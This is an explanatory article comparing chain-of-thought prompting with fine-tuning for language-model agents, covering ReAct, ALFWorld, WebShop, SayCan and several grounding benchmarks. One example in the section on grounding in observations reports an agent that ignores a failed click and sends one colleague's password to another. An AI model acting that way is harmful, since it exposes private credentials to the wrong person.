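# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Grounded Decision-Making in Language Models

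## How a language model makes decisions by prompt or by training

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its output depends on the text it receives (the prompt) and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To get a model to do a task with many steps, such as finding and buying a particular product on a website, developers can change either the prompt or the weights. Chain-of-thought prompting leaves the weights unchanged and uses a prompt that gets the model to reason in words before it acts. Fine-tuning trains the model further on records of the task or on the model's own attempts at it.

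Researchers often compare fine-tuning with chain-of-thought prompting, using prompting as the baseline. They also want the model's decisions to be grounded, which means roughly that something outside the model's own text, such as what it has just observed, constrains them. The result of the comparison depends on whether the goal is to complete tasks or to decide as a person would, since a model may complete more tasks without becoming more humanlike, or become more humanlike but complete fewer tasks.

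### Acting one step at a time

In a sequential decision task, each action changes what the agent sees and can do next. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the usual notation. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Everything up to that point forms the history, which they call the context:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy is the rule that turns this history into the next action. It gives each possible action $a_t$ a probability given the history $c_t$, written $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. A goal defines what counts as success, and a reward is the number the environment returns for reaching it, often only at the end.

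A language model can serve as the policy because both the history and the action can be text. A control program writes the goal and the first observation into the prompt. The model continues the text with a line such as "go to fridge 1". The control program carries out the command, appends the result, and has the model continue again. The model retains nothing between steps except this growing text. It produces each line one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

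This arrangement doesn't limit the model to legal commands, so the control program has to handle invalid output. In the household set-up of *Cortex* (2026), the program looks for a command between a pair of action tags. If it finds none, it replies that it found no action and that the task is not complete. If a command makes no sense in the current state, the reply is that nothing happened, and the model has to infer why.

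### A household and a shop

Language-model researchers in this area often use two simulated environments, mostly in text form. The first is a household. Shridhar and colleagues introduced it in *ALFWorld* so that an agent could learn general policies in a text game and then carry them out in ALFRED, a visual simulation of household chores. Yao and colleagues use the text game. Each game opens with a list of the furniture in a room and a task, such as putting a clean lettuce on the dining table. The agent can go to a numbered place, open it, take an object, clean, heat or cool the object, switch on a lamp, and put things down. There are six kinds of task: move an object; move it after cleaning, heating or cooling it; examine it under a lamp; or move two objects. A game can have more than fifty locations and take even an expert policy more than fifty steps. The opening list names only furniture,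 so it helps to know that desk lamps tend to stand on desks, and a language model has learned a good deal of this from ordinary text.

WebShop, the second environment, is a mock online store with 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 instructions written by people. A typical instruction is to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish, priced under 140 dollars. The agent can search, open a product, choose options such as colour or size, go back, and buy. The score is the share of the requested attributes that the purchased product has, and an episode counts as a success only if the product meets every requirement. In one episode, the instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. A model that wrote only actions opened the first search result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps at 85 dollars, bought it, and scored 0.125.

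### One game without thoughts

Yao and colleagues also print a complete ALFWorld game, played several times under different prompts. The task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. With a prompt whose examples contain only actions, the model finds no knife on countertop 1, then goes to countertop 2 and takes one. It should then go to the sink, but it returns to countertop 1 and tries to clean the knife with the sink basin from there, which has no effect. It walks to countertop 3 and tries to take a second knife, which also has no effect. It goes back to countertop 2 and tries to take the first knife, which it is already carrying. Then it returns to countertop 1, tries to clean the knife again, and repeats this circuit until the record ends.

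The paper's opening example shows a similar error. A model that writes no thoughts fails to infer from the history that sink basin 1 contains no pepper shaker, and it keeps issuing commands as if the shaker were there. In both games, the text already contained the information that would have prevented the error. According to the paper, the step from history to correct action can be highly implicit and take a lot of computation, and a model that has to write the action immediately can do little of that computation.

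### Writing the reasoning down first

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model room to reason before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps, in natural language, that lead to the final output. The prompt contains a few worked examples, each with a question, reasoning and an answer, followed by a new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. The worked answer shows both steps, 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11, while an ordinary prompt would give only the 11. The new question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. With the worked prompt, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got 9. The study used the same eight hand-written examples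 for four of its five arithmetic test sets and did not change the model's weights.

When Wei and colleagues had the model answer before giving its reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, which allows extra computation but has no content, worked no better. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting therefore seems to come from meaningful words written before the answer. It appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (weights), while smaller models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from each other.

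A prompt can also give only an instruction, with no examples. The baseline prompt for ALFWorld in *Cortex* describes the household, lists the output format, and has the model "first think step by step about the current condition" and plan before it gives its action. In a few-example prompt for a task with actions, each example has to be an entire episode. *ReflAct* (2025) includes one in which the agent is told to put a spray bottle on a toilet. Its first thought lists the likely places, it finds the bottle in the second cabinet, and short thoughts mark the move from finding to taking to placing. Because prompts are text, researchers can rewrite them to see which words matter. One prompt in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the structure of such an episode, but its opening thought refers to "the object" and "the desired location"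 instead of the apple and the side table.

Wei and colleagues' examples go from question to answer without any contact with the world in between. ReAct, the method that gave Yao and colleagues their title, extends the idea to sequential tasks by having the model alternate written thoughts, actions and observations. Formally, they enlarge the set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all pieces of language. An output from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It only joins the history. A lecture from Princeton NLP (2026), the university's language-processing group, spells out the resulting loop: after each observation the model first produces a thought, and then an action from a history that now includes the thought. Writing $z_t$ for the thought and $\theta$ for the weights,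 the two draws are

$$z_t \sim p_\theta(z \mid c_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_\theta(a \mid c_t, z_t)$$

and the policy that results is an average over all the thoughts the model might have written:

$$\pi(a_t \mid c_t) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid c_t)\, p_\theta(a_t \mid c_t, z)$$

The same weights produce the thought and the action. A thought can change the action only by being part of the text the model continues from, and the formula does not require the two to agree. *ReAct*, Yao and Cao's (2022) summary of the work on Google's research blog, describes a clear case of influence, in which the model was failing an ALFWorld game but changed course and completed the task after a person edited two of its thoughts. The link is looser in the banana chip episode. The version with thoughts rejected the strawberry product, found the right one, and wrote that the pack of six looked good to buy, but it then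 clicked on the pack of sixteen, which was correct, and got the full score.

Designers choose how often the model writes a thought. The *Cortex* instruction requires one at every turn. For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues wrote examples with thoughts only at the turning points and let the model choose when to write them.

### The same game with thoughts

With that kind of prompt, the model begins the knife game with a thought that splits the order into parts: find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, and put it on a countertop. In a second thought, it lists the places where knives tend to be and proposes to check them one by one. It visits six cabinets and three drawers without opening any of the closed ones, and reaches the knife only at its eleventh stop, whereas the run without thoughts reached it at its second. But after taking the knife, the model writes that it next needs to clean it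 at the sink basin. It does so, notes that the knife now has to go on a countertop, and puts it there.

The thought after the pick-up contains no new information. It puts the next subgoal where it most affects the next command, and the other run went wrong at that point.

The content of the thoughts matters too, as a third run of the game illustrates. In this run, the prompt's examples had thoughts at nearly every step, but they only restated the current goal. The model wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", which combines finding and cleaning into one step. It took the dirty knife, put it on countertop 1, and then repeated the command to put it there. Yao and colleagues suspect that the wording led the model to treat the knife as already clean. They chose these runs as illustrations, and one game is weak evidence, but the prompts with ReAct's thoughts did perform better across all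 134 test games.

### Changing the weights

Each of those runs is a trace, the record of one attempt at a task, including its observations, its actions and, if someone recorded it, the reasoning in between. (Yao and colleagues use "reasoning trace" more narrowly, for a thought.) Traces can come from people, a larger model or a hand-built program. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce such traces by changing its weights so that, given the history up to some step, whatever the trace records next becomes more probable. Reward-based fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model make its own attempts and changes the weights so that the successful ones become more likely. This requires a way to score attempts but no recorded solutions.

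In the notation above, a prompt puts extra text $e$ in front of the history, so the model draws from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid e, c_t)$ with $\theta$ unchanged, while fine-tuning changes $\theta$. A prompt needs only a handful of examples, which can be written in an afternoon, whereas large collections of good written reasoning are expensive to make. Prompting also lets one set of weights serve any number of tasks, which Wei and colleagues count as one of its main attractions. However, the prompt has to fit into the model's input, and Yao and colleagues note that complex tasks with many possible actions need more demonstrations than their models' input limit allowed. Fine-tuning avoids this limit because what the model has learned is stored in its weights and does not need to be repeated in the input at every step.

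Both prompted and fine-tuned models can write out thoughts before they act. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned models of 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 traces in which a prompted model of 540 billion parameters had answered a question correctly, training them to produce the whole sequence, including the thoughts. They also fine-tuned versions on actions alone. If a paper compares a prompted model that reasons with a fine-tuned model that does not, a difference in results could come from the training or from the reasoning.

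The prompted side of the comparison has changed since 2022, as most current models are now reasoning models. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines these as models that output an intermediate text working through the task step by step. OpenAI's o1 made them popular in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later, with a published training method. This method is reward-based fine-tuning on problems that a computer can check, mainly mathematics and code. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a reward for the format of its response. The training does not directly reward the reasoning text, but the model still learned to write explanations, backtrack and correct itself. Raschka describes reasoning models as a standard part of new releases, often with several settings for how much they reason.

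A reasoning model trained with rewards already tends to think step by step without being told to. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the prompt drew out the reasoning. When a 2026 experiment prompts a reasoning model and calls the condition training-free, the term can only mean that nobody trained the model on the particular task. Prompting and training were not fully separate even in 2022. With the same ReAct prompts, a version of GPT-3 completed 78 percent of the ALFWorld games, while the larger PaLM model completed 71 percent. Yao and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have done better because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Turning a current model's reasoning down to its lowest setting comes closer to the conditions of Wei and colleagues' experiments but does not reproduce them, because the model keeps the weights it learned through reward-based training.

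## What it means for a model's decision to be grounded

Researchers differ on which outside constraint a model's decision must meet to be grounded. Roboticists usually want the machine to be able to carry out the action. Developers of agents that read and search want each action to fit what the agent has observed. Some reinforcement learning researchers want the agent to have learned from the results of its own actions. Researchers who use cognitive architectures, programs that simulate human thinking, want the model to decide the way a person does. Each constraint has its own test, and an agent can pass one and fail another.

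### The symbol grounding problem

An older use of the word concerns meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that manipulates them purely by their shape. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, but someone learning a first language would find only more meaningless marks in each definition. Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. A learner picks up the visual features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, "horse" becomes the name of that category, and such names can then be used to describe other things.

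Philosophers still disagree about whether language models have this problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that the models can be related to the world in ways that ground their outputs, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) maintains that ChatGPT lacks direct grounding through senses and movement. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models get around the problem by working on texts whose human authors had already connected the words to things.

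Engineers can test an agent's decisions without settling whether its words mean anything to it. A robot that never attempts an impossible action has a useful property either way.

### Grounded in feasible actions

A decision is grounded in feasible actions if the agent can carry it out in its current situation. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) measured this separately from whether a plan made sense. They had models write step-by-step plans for 88 household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome. A plan was executable if the simulator recognised its steps and each step's preconditions were met. For example, the fridge had to be open before the agent could take milk from it. Human raters judged whether the steps would complete the task.

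The raters accepted 78 percent of the largest GPT-3 model's plans, but only 8 percent were executable. The researchers then replaced each step, as the model produced it, with the most similar of the simulator's 47,522 permitted steps. They also used a related task as the example in the prompt. The share of executable plans rose to 73 percent, but the share the raters accepted fell to 66 percent, partly because some plans ended early when the simulator had no suitable action.

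These plans took no account of what was in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, added that information in SayCan, a system for a robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". For an instruction $i$, the language model gives the probability that the description $\ell_\pi$ of a skill $\pi$ is the right next step. A separate value function, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the probability that the skill will succeed ($c_\pi$) from the current state $s$. SayCan multiplies the two:

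$$p(\text{progress} \mid i, s, \ell_\pi) \propto p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Ahn and colleagues call the first factor world-grounding and the second task-grounding. They multiply the two, assuming that a failed skill makes no progress. Suppose someone asks for a sponge and none is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while the value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. It then adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again.

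Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, raters judged 84 percent of SayCan's plans correct, compared with 67 percent when the system used only the language model's score and not the feasibility score. Adding the feasibility score helped most on instructions that depended on the state of the robot and the kitchen, raising the share of correct plans from 18 to 64 percent, although there were only 11 such instructions. Both versions scored 93 percent on the 15 instructions that already spelled out the task in structured language.

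A feasible plan can still fail when the robot carries it out. SayCan completed 74 percent of the instructions in the mock kitchen. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, it planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them. SayCan also receives feedback only through the value function at the current step, so it may not detect that an earlier skill failed.

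### Grounded in observations

A decision is grounded in observations if it fits the information the agent has received. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) test for the opposite in *MIRAGE-Bench*, counting an action as hallucinated if it contradicts the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observation. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated office has to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the one with Mike. The agent carries on as if the click had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

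The researchers collected moments from six test environments where an agent made a mistake, and saved the agent's full input from just before it. They kept only cases in which that input contained enough evidence for a correct decision, so missing information could not explain a failure. Other models then had to produce the next action, and a judge model classified it as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The tested models hallucinated in 26 to 44 percent of cases. Because the researchers had picked moments where earlier agents went wrong, these rates don't show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work. The judge model also agreed with human labels on only about three quarters of a sample of 160.

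DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated less overall than the company's ordinary chat model, at 26 percent versus 36 percent. The difference was much larger when the history contained an error that the environment had pointed out, at 7 percent versus 34 percent. But when a colleague asked a question that the agent had no information to answer, the reasoning model did worse, at 43 percent versus 27 percent. The comparison is incomplete because some cases were too long for the two models. Still, it suggests that reasoning can help an agent use its observations but doesn't stop it from inventing information that is missing from them.

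An agent can also ask for information it doesn't have. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Asking Before Acting*, wrote prompts that teach a model to ask questions before it acts, such as where the notebook is before it searches the office. GPT-3.5 completed 85 percent of unseen ALFWorld games with these prompts and 65 percent with ReAct prompts. The asking agent had an advantage, though, since a second language model answered its questions from a description of where the objects were.

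### Grounded in consequences

An agent can learn how its environment responds by trying things out. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) call the result functional grounding, meaning that the environment's dynamics constrain how the agent processes symbols internally, so that it can use those symbols to predict and control what happens. Functional grounding always refers to a particular environment, which can be a simulated one with its own physics.

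They measured grounding by the model's success rate after training, and then by how well that success held up under changes. Their environment, BabyAI-Text, describes a room full of objects in words and accepts six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". The policy is Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, which assigns a probability to each permitted command. Training adjusts its weights using a reward for reaching the goal. On a mixture of tasks, the model reached a success rate of 0.9 after about 600,000 steps. A version without most of the pretrained weights was still below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps, so training worked much better when the model could build on what it had learned from text.

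Carta and colleagues then tested the model with different words. Nouns unseen in training did not affect its success rate, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered it by 13 percent. The researchers conclude that the model had grounded the words that describe the room's geometry, such as "in front". Replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered the success rate by 87 percent, to 0.12. In French, the model succeeded at a simple navigation task 2 percent of the time, while random choices succeeded 30 percent of the time. What the model had learned about the room depended heavily on the command words used in training.

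They also compared practice with imitation. On the navigation task, a model that practised for 400,000 steps succeeded 82 percent of the time, while one trained on 400,000 recorded steps of a program that always succeeds reached 73 percent. With invented names, the figures were 74 and 63 percent. Practice lets a model try actions the expert didn't take and learn from the results, which the recordings don't include. The imitating model's scores are uncertain by about 8 points, so this is moderate evidence, from one small environment, that practice adds something.

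### Grounded in a human decision process

A decision is grounded in a human decision process if the model reaches it as a person would, using the same information in a similar way. Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) use "grounded" in this sense in *Cognitive LLMs*, where they claim "improved grounded decision-making" for a model they trained on the output of ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. They tested how well the model predicted the choices of ACT-R's simulated decision-maker. In the abstract of the later journal version, they describe the gain as "better representations of human decision-making behaviors", which is closer to what they measured.

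The usual measures are the share of choices that the model predicts correctly and the negative log-likelihood. For $n$ recorded choices $y_1, \dots, y_n$, made in situations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the latter is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x_k)$$

A model that assigns a probability of one half to each option in every binary choice scores $\log 2$, or 0.693, and lower scores are better. Neither measure depends on whether the choices were good, so if people make a particular mistake, a model has to predict it to score well. Both measures use only the choices, so they provide indirect evidence about the process that produced those choices.

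### Three hard cases

A good test of whether an agent's decisions are grounded in observations is to change something relevant and check whether its action changes too. An agent that has memorised the solution to one household game can recite it without using its observations. As long as every object stays where it was, all its commands are feasible and none contradicts an observation. But if someone moved the knife to another drawer, the agent would still try to take it from the old one. An agent trained by reward on only one game may also be reciting, so Carta and colleagues' altered rooms are better evidence of grounding than success in training. Huang and colleagues found a cruder form of recitation in GPT-2, a small model that produced executable plans five times as often as the largest GPT-3 model, mostly because it repeated the example from its prompt regardless of the task.

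A model can also copy an expert's choices without using the information behind them. Suppose an expert opens the fridge because she has just seen the lettuce inside, while a model trained on her games opens it because lettuce tasks usually lead there. Their choices match when the lettuce is in the fridge, but when it is on the table, the model still opens the fridge and the expert does not. Harnad, drawing on Wittgenstein, distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it. A thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", although nothing in it represents that rule. The model likewise behaves in accordance with the expert's procedure without following it. It can score well on how closely it matches her choices, but its decisions are not grounded in her decision process. Chen and colleagues tried to address this by fine-tuning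 a version of their agent on both the expert's actions and questions such as whether it had already seen the notebook, since the answer determines whether it needs to ask.

An agent may also read every observation correctly and still fail because it doesn't know the software or plans badly. Such an agent is grounded in its observations but inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues would call its action wrong but not hallucinated. Their example is navigating to the wrong page, whereas clicking a button that doesn't exist is a hallucinated action. They treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, which leaves out cases where an agent invents a fact and still gets the right result.

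### ReAct's audit of 200 answers

Both kinds of mismatch between grounding and accuracy appear in the question-answering experiments of Yao and colleagues. They tested PaLM on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on Fever, which requires labeling claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. PaLM had to reason from memory when given a chain-of-thought prompt. A ReAct prompt also let it search for a Wikipedia page and see its first five sentences, then look up the next sentence containing a given phrase.

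ReAct did better than chain-of-thought prompting on Fever, with 60.9 percent correct against 56.3 percent. It did slightly worse on HotpotQA, where 27.4 percent of its answers exactly matched the reference answer, against 29.4 percent. To see why the methods failed, the researchers sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each and labelled all 200 by hand.

| Outcome | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
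|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| Reasoning and facts also correct | 94% | 86% |
| False reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Incorrect answers** | | |
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Right answer, worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

The two methods failed about equally often, so the shares are easy to convert into rates over all questions. Failures from hallucination fell from about 40 percent of questions to none in the sample, while failures from reasoning errors rose from about 11 to 34 percent. The difference among correct answers, three cases against seven, could be chance, but the changes among the failures are too large to be chance.

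Yao and colleagues attribute ReAct's extra reasoning errors to its fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which makes the reasoning less flexible. They classified one frequent failure, a loop in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions, as a reasoning error. *MIRAGE-Bench*, however, counts repeating a completed step as a hallucination because it contradicts the history. By that standard, ReAct's hallucination rate would probably not be zero.

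The best HotpotQA result, 35.1 percent, came from a method that first used ReAct to look things up. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the method took the most common answer from a set of chain-of-thought attempts. Accuracy rose, although some answers again came from memory alone. On Fever, the reverse order worked best, at 64.6 percent. The model reasoned from memory first and used Wikipedia only if no answer came up in at least half of the attempts.

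Fine-tuning changed the ranking. After training on ReAct traces, the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model. Training on answers alone, or on reasoning without lookup, worked much less well. Yao and colleagues argue that these two kinds of training teach a model to memorise facts, some of them possibly false, while traces with lookup teach it how to find facts.

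The audit's labels record whether the thoughts and facts were correct. They don't measure whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it stated what actually determined the action. A model could write a true sentence about a Wikipedia page and still answer from memory, and the audit would count that as a success. (Zhang and colleagues use "unfaithful" differently, for an action that contradicts the model's input.) Finding out what determined an answer requires other experiments, such as editing a thought and seeing whether the action changes.

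On HotpotQA, lookup tied ReAct's answers more closely to observations, but the model reasoned worse and got slightly fewer questions right. Huang and colleagues' plans became more feasible but less correct. A claim that a method "improves grounding" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the decisions are grounded in and how the researchers measured grounding.

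## What chain-of-thought prompting achieves on multi-step tasks

Chain-of-thought prompting does not change the model's weights, so it can help on a multi-step task only by changing the text the model continues from. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, which differ in when the model reasons and how much of that reasoning is still in the context when it acts.

### Planning, interleaving, voting and retrying

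The simplest way is to plan once and then act. In the strictest version, the model writes down every action in advance, without seeing any of the results. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) tested this with two reasoning models in MiniGrid, a simulated grid in which an agent has to turn and walk to a green square. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote a working plan for an empty 16-by-16 grid and nearly managed one for a 5-by-5 grid. It produced no plan for a 9-by-9 grid divided by a wall with a gap in it. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed on all three. In a looser version, the plan stays at the top of the context and each new observation is added below it, so the model can depart from the plan when it finds something unexpected.

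ReAct adds thoughts between actions, so the agent can base each thought on what it has just seen. These thoughts make the context grow faster, and a mistaken thought stays in it.

In voting, the model answers the same question many times, with some randomness, and a program takes the most common answer. This adds nothing to the context. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of thought per question, which raised accuracy from 29.4 to 33.4 percent on HotpotQA and from 56.3 to 60.4 percent on Fever. Votes are easy to count when every chain ends in a short answer. Voting is harder in a household game, where the agent would have to vote on each command or play the whole game several times, and two good attempts might search the room in different orders.

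Reflexion, a method from 2023, lets an agent try again after a failure. A second model writes a criticism of the failed attempt, and the program restarts the task with that criticism in the prompt. In *Towards Autonomous Agents*, Dutta and Hsiao (2024) built a variant in which the same model acts and writes the criticism. If their agent has not finished an ALFWorld game after 50 steps, the program appends a line reporting the failure and the words "New plan:", and the model continues from there. The next attempt starts with this new text but without the record of the old attempt. In one game, the agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. It spent its first attempt trying to pick up a second pillow from the sofa, where there was only one. It then wrote that it had been stuck in a loop looking there, and completed the second attempt in 38 steps.

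Retrying requires a failure signal and a task that can be restarted. A simulated shop provides both, but a real one does not always. *DICE* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) reports that Reflexion completed 74.6 percent of ALFWorld games with five attempts, while ReAct completed 57.5 percent with one. Five attempts without self-criticism would probably have produced some of that gain.

### ReAct on household and shopping tasks

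The best-known evidence that thoughts help an agent act comes from a 2022 experiment in which Yao and colleagues had PaLM play ALFWorld. They wrote thoughts for three training games from each of the six task types. Each prompt contained an ordered pair of these games, so there were six possible prompts per type, and the examples always matched the task type of the game PaLM had to play. For comparison, the researchers removed the thoughts from the same examples.

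The best ReAct prompt completed 71 percent of the 134 test games, compared with 45 percent for the best prompt with only actions. Even the worst ReAct prompt did slightly better, at 48 percent. The ReAct prompts averaged 57 percent, which is a better estimate than 71 of how a new prompt would have performed, because the researchers chose the best prompt by its score on the test games.

Without thoughts, results also depended heavily on the choice of examples. The scores by task type appear to use the best of the six prompts for each type separately. Averaged over the types, they are 64 percent for actions only and 75 percent for ReAct, a much smaller gap than the one between 45 and 71. Choosing the best prompt for each type favors whichever method varies more, so the 11-point gap probably understates the benefit of thoughts. On tasks with two objects, the best score was 41 percent for both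 methods.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the kind of thought mattered. They wrote prompts in which the thoughts only described the current state and what remained to be done, in the style of Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics system. The best of these prompts completed 53 percent of the games. Without thoughts that broke down the goal, the model often misjudged whether it had finished a subgoal, and without common-sense thoughts about where objects tend to be, it struggled to find them. The game in which the model put a dirty knife on the countertop used a prompt of this kind, but it was not typical, because cleaning was the only type of task where these prompts did better than ReAct's, with an average of 59 percent against 39.

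The experiment also included BUTLER, an agent from the ALFWorld paper trained to imitate 100,000 expert traces for each task type, which completed 37 percent of the games in its best run. Prompting beat training here, but the prompted model had 540 billion parameters and had already learned from a vast amount of text. Micheli and Fleuret got much better results than BUTLER by fine-tuning GPT-2 on only 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues mention this agent in a footnote but left it out of the comparison because its training had mixed all the task types.

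With a single example in its prompt, ReAct made a fully correct purchase for 40 percent of 500 WebShop instructions, compared with 30.1 percent for prompting with actions alone. An agent trained on 1,012 human traces reached 29.1 percent, and 28.7 percent after further reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions. Adding thoughts raised the average score, which gives partial credit, only from 62.3 to 66.6, so many of the extra successes may have been purchases that would otherwise have missed a requirement or two. Expert human shoppers succeeded 59.6 percent of the time, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

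### Which part of the prompt does the work

Comparing prompts with and without thoughts does not reveal what it is about the thoughts that helps. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati went further in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They kept the ALFWorld games and the program around the model as they were, changed only the examples in the prompt, and tested four models that were current in spring 2024. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60 because of the cost. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

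| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct prompt) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions instead of advice | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Objects and furniture renamed | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
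| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Moving ReAct's thoughts to the start turns it into the looser form of one-time planning. Verma and colleagues had to remove specific locations from these thoughts, since an agent can't know at the start which cabinet holds the spray bottle. All three OpenAI models improved by 17 to 20 points, while Claude did slightly worse. They conclude that interleaving thoughts with actions is not what makes ReAct work. The result is good evidence against interleaving, at least for these models, but not against written reasoning, which the altered prompt still contains.

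They also conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little. To test this, they replaced the thoughts with a stock prompting phrase that contains no information about the task. In another version, the examples gave no advice on what to do next and instead included two invalid actions, each followed by the simulator's reply that nothing happened. The GPT models did about as well as before or better. But Claude, which had the highest score with the original prompt, lost 27 points with the stock phrase. That is more than the roughly 17 points below which a difference could easily be chance with 60 games per prompt. The examples with failed actions also give the model new information. They show what an invalid command looks like and how the simulator responds, while the original examples contain no invalid commands.

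How closely the examples matched the task had the largest effect. When both examples came from a different type of task, every model fell below 7 percent. Verma and colleagues infer that the models find a similar solution in the prompt and adapt it, and that their apparent reasoning is mostly this kind of retrieval.

Part of the collapse has a simpler explanation. ReAct's original ALFWorld prompt doesn't list the commands, so the model has to learn them from the examples. In this experiment, a model that had to put an object somewhere got two examples of examining an object under a lamp, neither of which shows the command for putting an object down. Even a person who reasons well might fail in the same position.

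Two smaller tests with GPT-3.5-Instruct make this explanation less convincing. In one, the examples showed how to move one object and the task was to move two. The model had seen every command it needed and only had to repeat the procedure, but its success rate fell from 52 percent to 9 percent. In the other, the examples showed how to heat an object, which includes putting it in the microwave, and the task was only to put an object somewhere. Success fell from 18 percent to zero. The inference about similarity therefore holds up fairly well for this model. The evidence on renaming is more mixed. Changing "cabinet" to "cupboard" and making 35 similar replacements in the examples ruined GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance but had no clear effect on GPT-3.5-Instruct's.

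### Choosing the examples automatically

If prompting depends on relevant examples, someone has to supply them. Verma and colleagues regard this as a serious burden, because a prompt writer would need a suitable example for every kind of task. The best reply is that a program can do the selecting. In DICE, Wang and colleagues first run an agent on a small set of tasks and store its successful traces. Before each new action, a small language model extracts from the agent's history $t$ the knowledge that is likely to carry over to other tasks, $K_t$, and does the same for each stored trace $d$. The program then picks the trace

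$$d^\star = \arg\max_d \; \mathrm{sim}(K_d, K_t)$$

where sim measures how close the two are, and puts it in the prompt in place of the previous example. (It can pick several traces in the same way.) Wang and colleagues derive this rule from information theory, but after their approximations it amounts to choosing the closest match. An agent that is searching for a knife can thus get an example of searching, and later one of cleaning.

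With GPT-3.5-Turbo, DICE raised ReAct's success rate from 57.5 to 67.9 percent on ALFWorld and from 28 to 35 percent on WebShop. On two-object ALFWorld tasks, the rate doubled from 23.5 to 47.1 percent. Adding DICE to Reflexion raised its success rate from 74.6 to 82.1 percent.

The 57.5 percent figure calls for some caution. Verma and colleagues got 27.6 percent from a model of the same name with the ReAct prompt. Wang and colleagues' ReAct scores for the six task types are also all within two points of the averages that Yao and colleagues reported for PaLM, a different model. This could be a coincidence, but a comparison within DICE is safer. When the program chose its examples once, at the start of each task, it completed 61.2 percent of the ALFWorld games and 31.3 percent of the WebShop instructions. Choosing again at every step added 6.7 points on ALFWorld and 3.7 on WebShop.

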